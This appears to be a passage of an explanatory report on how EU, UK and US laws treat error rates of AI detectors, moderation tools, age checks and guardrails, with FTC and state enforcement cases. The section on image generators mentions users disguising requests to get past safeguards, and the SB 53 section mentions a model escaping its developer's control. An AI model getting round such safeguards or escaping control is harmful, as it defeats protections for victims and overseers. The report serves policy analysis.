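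The grading company cannot calculate the combined figure without knowing how the guardrail performs. Article 25(4) requires the company and the guardrail vendor to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The Act does not list what a guardrail vendor must supply, but the company would probably need both error rates, the threshold and a description of the test. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model.

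In July 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (whichever is lower for smaller companies). The duty may become the Act's most common source of error rates for guardrails, though only the vendor's customer is sure to see them. An "as is" clause would not excuse the vendor from supplying the information.

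### When the duty starts

The accuracy requirements were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The suppliers' duty under Article 25(4) follows the same dates. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, therefore gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

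Products already on the market when the requirement takes effect may be exempt. For example, a provider that lawfully puts an exam monitor on the market in November 2027 can keep selling the same model without declaring its accuracy, as long as it never significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, which could affect state schools and universities if they count as public authorities.

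The grace period is less useful for an AI-text detector than for a lift, because the vendor has to keep updating the detector as new language models appear, and at some point the updates will amount to a significant change. The Act doesn't specify whether retraining the model or moving the threshold counts as one. A cautious provider would assume that a retrained model with different error rates is a new design, but others will surely argue that it isn't.

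### How accurate is "appropriate"?

The Act sets no minimum accuracy for any product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, benchmarks, guidelines or court decisions that explain what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is. They argue that there is no purely technical answer, because a provider has to make four choices that each involve judging which errors matter.

Suppose a provider is choosing between two versions of an exam monitor and tests both on the same 20,000 exam sittings. The student cheated in 400 of them.

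| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats caught | 200 of 400 | 360 of 400 |
| Honest students flagged | 98 of 19,600 | 784 of 19,600 |
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 95.9% |
| Share of flags correct | 67% | 31% |

The provider first selects its metrics. Version A has the higher accuracy, but Version B catches far more cheats. Even a tool that flagged nobody would have higher accuracy (98%) than Version B.

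The provider then has to decide how to weigh the metrics against each other, and the students affected have no say. If a missed cheat is exactly as bad as a false accusation, Version A is better, with 298 errors to Version B's 824. Version B is better only if a missed cheat is more than about 4.3 times as bad as a false accusation. Most universities would presumably consider a false accusation worse, but an examining body for airline pilots might not.

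The provider also chooses which data to measure accuracy on. If the test subjects were volunteers told to cheat, they may have been clumsier than real cheats. If few of them had a disability that affects eye movements, the test will understate how often the monitor wrongly flags students with such disabilities.

Finally, the provider has to decide what result is good enough. It might require the monitor to flag no more than 0.5% of honest students, a limit Version A barely meets. But the Act gives no basis for choosing 0.5% over 0.1%, and even at 0.1%, about 20 honest students would still be accused.

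European standards bodies are drafting a standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. It is meant to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics and what to document. Following it would be voluntary, but once the EU formally adopts it, authorities would presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues described it as still in preparation and expect it to set out procedures but leave the difficult choices to providers. The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks, but the researchers were uncertain whether anyone was developing them.

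Some of this vagueness is unavoidable, because a single minimum could not sensibly cover exam monitors, skin cancer detectors and police tools. But most providers assess their own compliance, and an authority would struggle to prove that 95.9% accuracy was inappropriate when nobody has defined an appropriate level. The duty to declare accuracy is probably more useful in practice, because a deployer can compare the declared figure with its own results without any agreement about how accurate exam monitors ought to be.

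### Safeguards on image generators

The Act already applies a different kind of performance test to image generators. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned certain AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers video and audio, and has no grace period for older systems.

A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for that purpose, as the makers of "nudification" apps do. It can also break the ban with an ordinary image generator if users can predictably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light. The European Union's examples of possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, prompt guardrails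 and content filters.

Whether a generator is legal can therefore depend on how well its guardrail works. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get round them. The word "demonstrably" implies that the provider needs test results. Testing only plainly worded requests would not be enough, because it is foreseeable that users will disguise theirs.

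There is no numerical limit here either. Suppose a generator receives 500 requests a day for banned images, and its safeguards stop 99% of them. Five still get through each day, or about 1,800 a year. The provider could argue that no available guardrail does better. An authority could answer that 1,800 victims a year is not reliable prevention. If a rival then reached 99.9%, the first provider's safeguards might no longer be state of the art, even though they had not got worse.

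Testing whether a system will produce child abuse material is also legally risky, because a tester who gets past the safeguards creates an illegal image. The ban allows testing where national law recognises a defence for it, so a provider may be able to test its safeguards fully in one member state but not in another.

The test gives providers little reason to worry about false positives. A guardrail that also blocked medical illustrations and ordinary swimwear would annoy customers, but it would not violate Article 5. Because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, many providers will probably set a low threshold for blocking and accept the complaints.

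The ban applies to the generator's provider and to anyone who deliberately uses a system to make such images. It does not apply directly to a company that only supplies the guardrail, but a provider that has to demonstrate adequate safeguards will want to know how often the guardrail catches disguised requests, and will probably want that rate in the contract.

### Detecting marked AI content

Article 50 of the Act also makes possible a kind of detector that works differently from GPTZero's. It requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. A detector for such marks looks for a signal the generator deliberately added, and does not have to judge the writing itself.

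Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, reports that the Commission published guidelines on the Article 50 transparency duties on 20 July 2026, before the duties took effect on 2 August. Providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add marks. The marking methods must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible, but Article 50 does not require anyone to declare an error rate for the detector.

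A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. An early draft from December 2025 would have had generator companies offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether content came from their system. Following the code does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can impose common rules if it is not.

None of this obliges independent detector companies to do anything. It also won't make their products unnecessary, because a mark detector can only find marks that exist and have survived editing. If a college's mark detector finds nothing in an essay, the student may have written it or may have used a model that adds no mark. A company that tested a mark detector only on marked text and then advertised that it catches "99% of AI text" would repeat Workado's mistake.

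### Misleading the authorities

A provider that answers an authority's request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If an authority asks for all the tests behind a declared accuracy of 98%, and the provider sends two good results but withholds a third test that showed 75%, it could be fined for the omission itself.

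In July 2026 the EU gave similar powers to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI systems that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A company may decline the office's informal requests but must not answer them misleadingly, and it must answer formal requests in full. The office can also inspect premises, demand access to the system, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies with a formal request.

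These fines apply only when a provider misleads an authority in reply to a request. If a provider overstated its product's accuracy only on its website, a customer would have to rely on advertising or contract law.

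## Reporting error rates where a law demands them

The EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk tool to declare the tool's accuracy. Other laws apply to companies that run online services or build large AI models, whatever their marketing claims. Of the laws in the table, only the two from the EU require companies to publish an error rate. British law mainly requires evidence that a tool works, and the American state laws require companies to describe their safeguards or offer a tool.

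| Law | Who has the duty | What they must provide | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Online services, except small firms | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation | European Commission or national authorities, plus auditors for the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU interim rules on child abuse material | Messaging and email services that choose to scan | Numbers and ratios of false positives | Data protection authorities and the Commission | Loss of the exemption, then penalties under privacy law |
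| UK Online Safety Act, detection tools | Developers who want accreditation | Test evidence, including a false positive rate | Ofcom or its appointee | No accreditation |
| UK Online Safety Act, age checks | Pornography sites and some social media | A "highly effective" check | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| California's SB 53 | The largest AI developers | A description of safeguards against catastrophe | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
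| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The largest AI developers | Much the same | State attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of popular image, video and audio generators | A free detection tool | State attorney general and local government lawyers | $5,000 per violation per day |

### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

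Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. If they use automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of those tools. Small firms are mostly exempt. Other services report at least once a year. Very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, report twice a year, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. Article 42 also requires these very large services to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

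The company that runs the service has to report error rates, even if it bought the tool from someone else. If a large games company screens its chat with Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, the law comes close to requiring it to measure both error rates itself, as Microsoft advises customers to do. A school that uses the self-harm tool from the earlier examples has no duty to report, because the DSA covers online services, not everyone who scans messages.

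Until mid-2025 each company designed its own report. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect* (2025) says that inconsistent reporting had made it hard to compare companies' moderation. Since 1 July 2025 companies have had to use the common templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024). One part covers automated moderation and its indicators of accuracy. In another, companies describe in words what their automated tools are for and what safeguards they apply.

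The first reports in this format came out in early 2026. Snap, which runs Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February as eleven data files, including one on automated moderation. It issued a second version on 1 April, so anyone quoting a figure from the report should say which version they used.

Companies report their figures in a common template, but the figures are comparable only if every company calculates them the same way. When the European Commission announced the new reports, its example of what readers could now compare was the volume of moderation decisions in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Volumes are fairly easy to compare, but error rates are much harder because neither Article 15 nor Article 42 specifies the numerator and denominator.

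### Six error rates for one system

Suppose an automated system examines a billion posts in six months, of which 2 million break the platform's rules. It removes a million posts. Of these, 950,000 did break the rules and 50,000 were harmless. Users appeal against 40,000 removals, and the platform restores 8,000 posts. Depending on the calculation, the platform could report any of these as its error rate:

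| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed ÷ all harmless posts | 0.005% |
| All wrong decisions ÷ all posts | 0.11% |
| Posts restored on appeal ÷ all removals | 0.8% |
| Harmless posts removed ÷ all removals | 5% |
| Posts restored on appeal ÷ all appeals | 20% |
| Harmful posts missed ÷ all harmful posts | 52.5% |

All of these are correct calculations. But if one platform reported 0.8% and another reported 5%, a reader would probably conclude that the first had the better system, even though the two systems could be identical.

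Error rates based on appeals count only the mistakes that appeals correct. In this example the platform wrongly removed 50,000 posts and restored 8,000, so 84% of its wrongful removals never appear in the figure. Many people don't bother to appeal, or don't know they can. A platform could also halve its reported error rate by making the appeal form harder to find, without improving its moderation. The rate also leaves out the 1,050,000 harmful posts that the system missed, because it is based only on appeals against removals.

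Outsiders often have little besides appeal figures to go on. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* looked at whether a spike in enforcement by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, meant that its systems had begun to remove more innocent material. That might have led more users to appeal. The total number of appeals stayed level, so the paper then examined how many succeeded. This is a sensible use of the available data, but a level number of appeals is weak evidence that the removals were correct, because users may have given up on appealing.

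A better method is to have trained people re-check a random sample of the system's decisions. Re-checking removals would find the 5%. To estimate the share of harmful posts missed, the platform would also have to sample posts that the system left up. Only 0.1% of those are harmful in this example, so a reviewer would have to read about 950 to find one miss.

The breakdown by language is useful because a system trained mostly on English may do badly in languages such as Maltese or Estonian. But error rates for any subgroup are uncertain when the sample is small. If the platform re-checked only 100 removals in each language, a difference between 5% in Maltese and 3% in Estonian could easily be due to chance.

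Even with identical methods, two platforms would measure slightly different things, because companies moderate mostly under their own rules. Removing a photograph could be correct on a children's service but an error on an art site. A platform with vague rules can also call almost any removal correct.

### Who checks the DSA reports

The European Commission supervises how very large platforms carry out these duties, and national authorities supervise the rest. A company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, separately from any lawsuit over the safety statistics it publishes. The maximum fine for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information is 1% of turnover.

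Very large platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors can see internal test records that the public can't, so they are better placed than anyone else outside the company to notice when a reported error rate is based only on appeals. But the system depends on companies publishing the audits. When KPMG (2026) compared the 2024 audit reports, it found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had published none by December 2025.

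### Scanning private messages for child abuse material

EU privacy law generally prohibits email and messaging services from scanning private communications without consent. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 created a temporary exemption for services that choose to look for child sexual abuse material or for adults grooming children. A service that uses the exemption must choose technology that keeps errors as low as possible, and it must publish an annual report and send it to its data protection authority and the European Commission. The report has to include the numbers and ratios of false positives for each technology, what the service did to limit errors, and the error rate it achieved.

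These requirements are more specific than the DSA's, but "ratio" is still ambiguous. Suppose a service scans 100 million images and flags 1,000, of which 100 are innocent. It could report that 10% of its flags were wrong, or that it wrongly flagged 0.0001% of innocent images. The 10% figure is far more useful to an authority deciding whether a flag justifies searching someone's home, while the 0.0001% figure is more relevant to a user who wants to know how likely the scanner is to flag a family photograph.

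Separate figures for each technology matter because the methods have different error rates. Many services compare an image's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images, which rarely produces a false match. Finding new illegal images or recognising grooming in a conversation requires a model to classify the content, and such models make more mistakes. A combined figure would mostly reflect whichever method the service used most. The regulation does not require a false negative rate, so the reports cannot show how much abuse the scanners miss.

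In its December 2023 review, the Commission found that companies had filed their first reports in different ways and that the data were insufficient to judge definitively whether the scanning was proportionate. That was the main question the figures were meant to help answer. Lawmakers have since had to decide whether to renew the exemption, and they have had no reliable evidence about how many innocent people it affects.

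In March 2026 the European Parliament supported extending the exemption to August 2027, a shorter and narrower extension than the Commission had proposed. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), talks with the Council, which represents the member states, failed, and members of the Parliament then rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The exemption lapsed on 3 April. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval to a replacement on 23 July. CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) says the replacement runs until 2028, while negotiations continue on a permanent law.

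The annual report was a condition of the old exemption, so services that rely on the renewed one presumably have to report too. Their figures for 2026 may be hard to compare with those of earlier years, because any service that scanned private messages between April and July did so without the exemption. A service that ignores the conditions loses the exemption, and its scanning may then be illegal under national privacy law.

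### Britain's minimum standards of accuracy

Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can order an online service to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. For terrorism the order can cover only public posts, but for CSEA it can also cover private messages. Ofcom or its appointee may accredit a tool only if the tool meets minimum accuracy standards that the government has approved. The government published the *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* on 4 September 2026.

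*Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), the draft that Ofcom sent to the government in May, set pass marks for the evidence that a developer submits. It contained no minimum catch rate or maximum false positive rate, although the name suggests one. The developer answers a set of questions, and an assessor gives each answer five points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, one point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or seems misleading. The assessor then converts the points into a score out of 100.

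To pass, a tool needed at least 80 on performance metrics and at least 40 on each of the other objectives, such as the quality of its test data. It also needed at least 60 on each of four broader principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability.

Suppose there are eight questions on performance metrics. A developer with six robust answers and two limited ones gets 32 of 40 points, which is a score of 80 out of 100, and passes. With five robust answers and three limited ones, it scores 70 and fails. With eight limited answers, it scores only 20. The marking is therefore fairly strict about documentation, but a score of 80 does not mean that the tool finds 80% of illegal images. A vendor that advertised "80 out of 100 for accuracy" would probably mislead most of its customers.

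The draft also required an overall score of at least 60, with the first three principles weighted at 30% each and maintainability at 10%. This requirement is redundant because a tool must already score at least 60 on each of the four principles to pass, so its weighted average cannot be below 60.

The draft required developers to evaluate the false positive rate. It did not name the false negative rate and referred only to "other appropriate performance metrics". The results had to show that the tool could detect the content and was suitable for the kind of service it was designed for. An assessor could presumably fail a tool with very poor results under this requirement, but the draft gave no figure at which a tool becomes unsuitable. On a service that handles a billion images a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about a million wrong flags daily, and 0.0001% means about a thousand.

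There is a reasonable case against setting a single error limit. A rate that is tolerable for a small forum could be disastrous on a huge messaging service, and a fixed limit on false positives would encourage developers to raise the threshold for flagging content until they passed, so their tools would miss more abuse. But a standard could require both the false positive rate and the miss rate, and set different limits for different uses. Without any limit, a platform that receives an order cannot tell from the accreditation how many of its users the tool will wrongly flag.

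The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, warned that a false positive could wrongly link someone to terrorism or child abuse, and asked for a robust standard with independent evaluation of the developer's evidence. Ofcom chose an audit and, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), rejected mandatory independent testing. An audit arguably meets the ICO's request, since someone other than the developer reads the evidence, but it doesn't show whether the tool would get the same results on data the developer had never seen. Independent testing would be difficult because the tester would need a large collection of illegal images, which few organisations may lawfully hold.

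The draft did not require developers to publish their error rates. It also stated that accreditation does not mean Ofcom has approved or endorsed a tool, so a vendor that called its accredited product "Ofcom-approved" would be making a false claim. A service that disobeys an order to use accredited technology risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules on age checks.

Ofcom has taken a similar approach to tools that platforms use to look for harmful content without such an order. Its draft guidance tells platforms to balance false positives against false negatives, so that they neither remove too much legitimate content nor miss too much harm. SCL's *Ofcom’s Proactive Technology Measures*, a legal commentary, objects that human rights law requires more than a sensible balance. Any restriction on speech must first be "prescribed by law", which means that people can tell from the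 rules roughly what will happen to them. Users can hardly do that if each platform picks its own threshold. Numerical limits would partly meet this objection, though users would still have to understand the rules that the tool enforces.

### "Highly effective" age checks

An age check is also a detector, since it has to detect under-age users. The Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The same requirement applies to social media services that are likely to attract children and do not prohibit pornography or content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. According to Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, the most serious failures can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

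Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) lists four criteria for a highly effective age check: technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness. This means the check should work in tests, keep working in real conditions, give consistent results from trustworthy evidence, and not do much worse for some groups of people than for others. Ofcom also names seven methods that could meet the criteria and some that could not, such as asking users to state their age.

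Ofcom has set no numerical limit, although companies asked for a limit in two consultations. In early 2025, Ofcom official Daniel Fitter told them that numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. Small differences in error rates now affect many people. Ofcom counted over 69 million checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025. If 1% of those were wrong, the services would have wrongly admitted or stopped about 690,000 people.

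The UK government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the biggest social media platforms from March 2027. On 29 October 2026, Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) reports that Ofcom supports four methods of checking age: bank records, digital ID services, matching a face to photo ID, and estimating age from a face. Face estimates can be wrong by a few years, so Ofcom suggests using a second method as well. Without a reported error rate, that inaccuracy can go unnoticed.

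Saying that age estimates are accurate to within "a few years" does not give an error rate. Suppose the estimates for people of any given age follow a bell curve centred on their real age, with a standard deviation of two years. The platform can let in everyone estimated to be at least 16, or it can require anyone estimated to be under 19 to prove their age in another way. Ofcom calls the second arrangement a "challenge age" approach.

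| Real age | Passes on face alone if the limit is 16 | Passes on face alone if the limit is 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 15 | 31% | 2% |
| 17 | 69% | 16% |
| 20 | 98% | 69% |

With the limit at 16, almost a third of 15-year-olds get in. Raising it to 19 stops nearly all of them, but then 84% of 17-year-olds and 31% of 20-year-olds need another form of proof. Stanciuc reports Ofcom's estimate that about 94% of 16- and 17-year-olds have photo ID, so the other 6% or so could be locked out despite being old enough. A platform's choice of limit therefore affects both error rates more than most software improvements would, and users can't know those rates unless the platform publishes them.

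Ofcom said in its July report that some services had not used a challenge age. It had more serious doubts about "age inference", in which a platform guesses users' ages from their activity. Some of the social media services most popular with children rely on their own inference systems, and Ofcom thought some of these may have failed to identify large numbers of children. It told services to replace or supplement inference unless they can show with reliable evidence that theirs is highly effective. This is similar to the FTC's substantiation rule, but a service needs the evidence even if it has never advertised its age check.

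The law is easiest to enforce when a provider has no checks at all. In September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding request for information. Enforcement is harder when checks exist but work badly. Burt's *Aylo’s device-level age checks may not meet ‘highly-effective’ bar* (2026) reports that Ofcom is investigating whether Pornhub's checks, which rely on the user's device, are good enough. Without a numerical limit, the two sides can agree on how often the checks fail and still disagree about whether they are "highly effective".

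### State laws on frontier AI developers

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The company can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety.

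California's SB 53 would normally require a developer to describe a guardrail it relies on to stop its model from helping people make biological weapons. It does not require the developer to state how many dangerous requests the guardrail blocks. But the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, and that covers any figure the developer chooses to give. If the developer wrote that its guardrail blocks 99% of such requests when its own tests showed 80%, California's attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million.

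SB 53 makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that honestly relied on a respectable test with a hidden flaw might therefore avoid liability. The same statement in an advertisement could still be deceptive under section 5 of the FTC Act, which does not require intent.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks. These are risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. A false claim about a self-harm filter would probably be outside the law, even if many users were at risk, because the harm would come from separate conversations. Companies that only sell guardrails are also outside it because they do not train frontier models.

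New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will not require developers to report error rates either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law. Like that law, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and prohibits false statements about them. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

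### California's free detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users in a year to offer the public a free tool that checks whether a file came from their system. The companies must also put hidden information in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. Legislators postponed the law's start from January to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that offered no tool for a year could owe about $1.8 million.

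The law sets no minimum accuracy for the tool and does not require the company to publish its error rates. The company must collect users' feedback on how well the tool works, but feedback has much the same weakness as appeals. A user who uploads a fake photograph and gets no result will often believe the photograph is real and have no reason to complain.

Like other mark detectors, the tool can't identify AI-generated content that carries no mark. It also looks only for one company's marks, so a person with a suspicious video might have to try several companies' tools. The duty doesn't cover text, so a college that wants to check an essay still has to rely on a commercial detector and whatever error rates its vendor chooses to publish.

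## What happens when a claim is false

A false accuracy claim can cost a company nothing or billions of dollars, depending largely on who takes action and under which law. The FTC can stop the claim and sometimes obtain money. Investors and competitors can sue over their own losses, and state attorneys general can often seek penalties even for a first violation. Business customers can often rely only on their contracts, which usually cap liability, and people injured when a tool fails need different legal grounds to sue.

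### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv, a Massachusetts company, makes a walk-through scanner called Evolv Express for schools, stadiums and hospitals. The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. When the FTC sued in November 2024, schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 schools had its scanners.

According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings, so nobody would have to empty their pockets. The company also claimed that the scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector, gave fewer false alarms, and cut labour costs by 70% because schools would need fewer guards.

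The claims about false alarms and staff were probably as important to buyers as the claim about weapons. A typical contract cost about five times as much as metal detectors, according to the digital rights group EFF, so schools needed a reason to pay extra. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that one Utah district leased its scanners for four years at a total cost of $280,000 and paid security staff another $250,000 each year. The staff would cost $1 million over the four years, more than three times as much as the scanners.

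In October 2022 the scanners at a school in Utica, New York, missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity setting, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. If that means half of unarmed people set off the alarm, a school of 1,000 pupils would have to search about 500 of them every morning. The district later cancelled its contract, NBC Chicago reported.

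Raising a detector's sensitivity means lowering its threshold. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and might require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand, much as they would with a metal detector. Some of Evolv's claims may have been roughly true, but not all at the same setting.

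A 2024 trial in the New York subway produced better figures. EFF reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a false positive rate of about 4%. The scanners also found 12 knives and no guns. If there were no other alarms, about 9% of alarms were correct. The figures don't show how many weapons the scanners missed.

The FTC's second allegation concerned a test report that Evolv had cited as validation by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint, which alleged that Evolv helped the testing organisation, a centre for safety at sports events, to design the experiment, worked with it to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. If this is true, a buyer who asked for independent evidence would have received a document that Evolv had helped to edit.

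Evolv settled, and the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) prohibits it from misrepresenting its scanners' performance, including detection accuracy, false alarm rates, labour costs and test results. Evolv can still advertise a figure if it is true and not misleading, although EFF described the order as a ban on any claims about these subjects. In a response quoted by NBC Chicago, Evolv said that the case concerned past marketing materials and that it had consistently encouraged customers to test products independently.

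Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and the schools had 60 days to accept the offer. Some customers did not want to cancel. The Utah district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and said pupils had brought in fewer weapons since it installed them. That may well be true even if the scanners miss many knives, because a scanner can deter pupils who believe it works.

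### Cancellation without refunds

Schools that cancelled did not get back what they had already paid. For example, a district that signed a four-year, $280,000 lease like the Utah district's in January 2023 and cancelled in January 2025 would avoid paying the remaining $140,000 but recover none of the first $140,000.

The reason is a limit on the FTC's powers. The agency sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets a court issue an injunction against a company that is breaking the law or about to. For decades the FTC also used section 13(b) to obtain refunds. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section does not authorize refunds, and overturned an award of about $1.27 billion.

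All five commissioners voted for the Evolv case, but they disagreed about the cancellation offer. Melissa Holyoak dissented from that part because she thought it amounted to rescission, the undoing of a contract, which the FTC can obtain only under section 19 of the Act. Ferguson supported the offer but thought it took the FTC to "the very edge of its authority". He argued that Evolv was still breaking the law by holding schools to contracts it had won through false claims, so a court could order it to stop. He said rescission would also restore both sides to their original position, including by returning the schools' money, so on his reasoning the offer was lawful because it came without refunds.

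### A face recogniser, a bullying filter and a hallucination rate

IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates available and was free of racial and gender bias, according to Akin's *FTC Continues Efforts Against Deceptive AI Practices* (2024). The FTC alleged that the company had no adequate evidence for either claim. The FTC also noted in its complaint that none of IntelliVision's algorithms had ranked among the 100 best in tests by NIST, the US government's standards institute. IntelliVision had advertised that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the FTC said the images came from about 100,000 people, with computer-made variants added.

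The claim of "one of the highest accuracy rates" contained no number, but NIST's public ranking made it easy to check. Most guardrails have no comparable ranking.

NGL Labs ran an app that let teenagers receive anonymous messages from friends. It claimed its AI moderation filtered out bullying and other harmful messages. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that this was false and that bullying remained common on the app. They also accused NGL of sending fake messages to keep users interested, then charging them for hints about who had sent the messages. NGL agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering anonymous messaging to anyone under 18.

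The NGL case also involved laws on online subscriptions and children's privacy, which let the FTC seek money in ways that section 5 alone does not. If NGL had only exaggerated its moderation, it would probably have paid much less. Its larger payment therefore does not show that the FTC takes false moderation claims more seriously than false weapons claims.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. The software was not a safety product, but the company advertised that its rate of "severe hallucinations", meaning serious invented statements, was below 0.001%, or fewer than one in 100,000. Texas's attorney general concluded that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals. Pieces settled in September 2024, denying wrongdoing and standing by its figures.

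By the rule of thumb for perfect tests, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support the claimed rate of less than one in 100,000. The result would also depend on what they counted as severe.

The five-year Texas settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised metric means and how it calculated the figure, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. This helps customers more than the order against Workado, which lets only the FTC demand the test records.

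| Company | Claim | Evidence against it | Remedy | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolv | Scanner detects all weapons and ignores harmless items | Missed knives; up to 50% false alarms at a sensitive setting | Ban on misrepresentations; some schools could cancel | None |
| IntelliVision | Among the most accurate software; no racial or gender bias | No adequate tests; outside the top 100 in NIST's ranking | Ban on misrepresentations and unsupported claims | None |
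| NGL Labs | AI filters out bullying | Bullying remained common | No anonymous messaging for under-18s | $5 million, for this and other violations |
| Pieces | Severe hallucination rate below 0.001% | State investigators thought the figure probably inaccurate; Pieces disagreed | Explain metrics or hire an auditor | None |

All four cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were false.

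### Why a first false claim is often cheap

The FTC can still obtain money for customers under section 19, but the process is slow. If the company has broken only section 5, the agency must first win a final order in its own administrative proceedings. It must then sue in federal court, as DLA Piper explains, and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A vendor that honestly relied on a poorly designed test might therefore owe its customers nothing, even though its advertising broke the law.

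Most companies settle before this, for an amount that depends on what each side thinks the FTC could eventually obtain. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms agreed to pay $930,000, which the agency intended to use for customer refunds. That gives some idea of the scale, but the firms had allegedly sold a product that did not exist, which is much worse than exaggerating a detector's accuracy. accessiBe paid $1 million over claims that its AI tool could make websites meet accessibility guidelines, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

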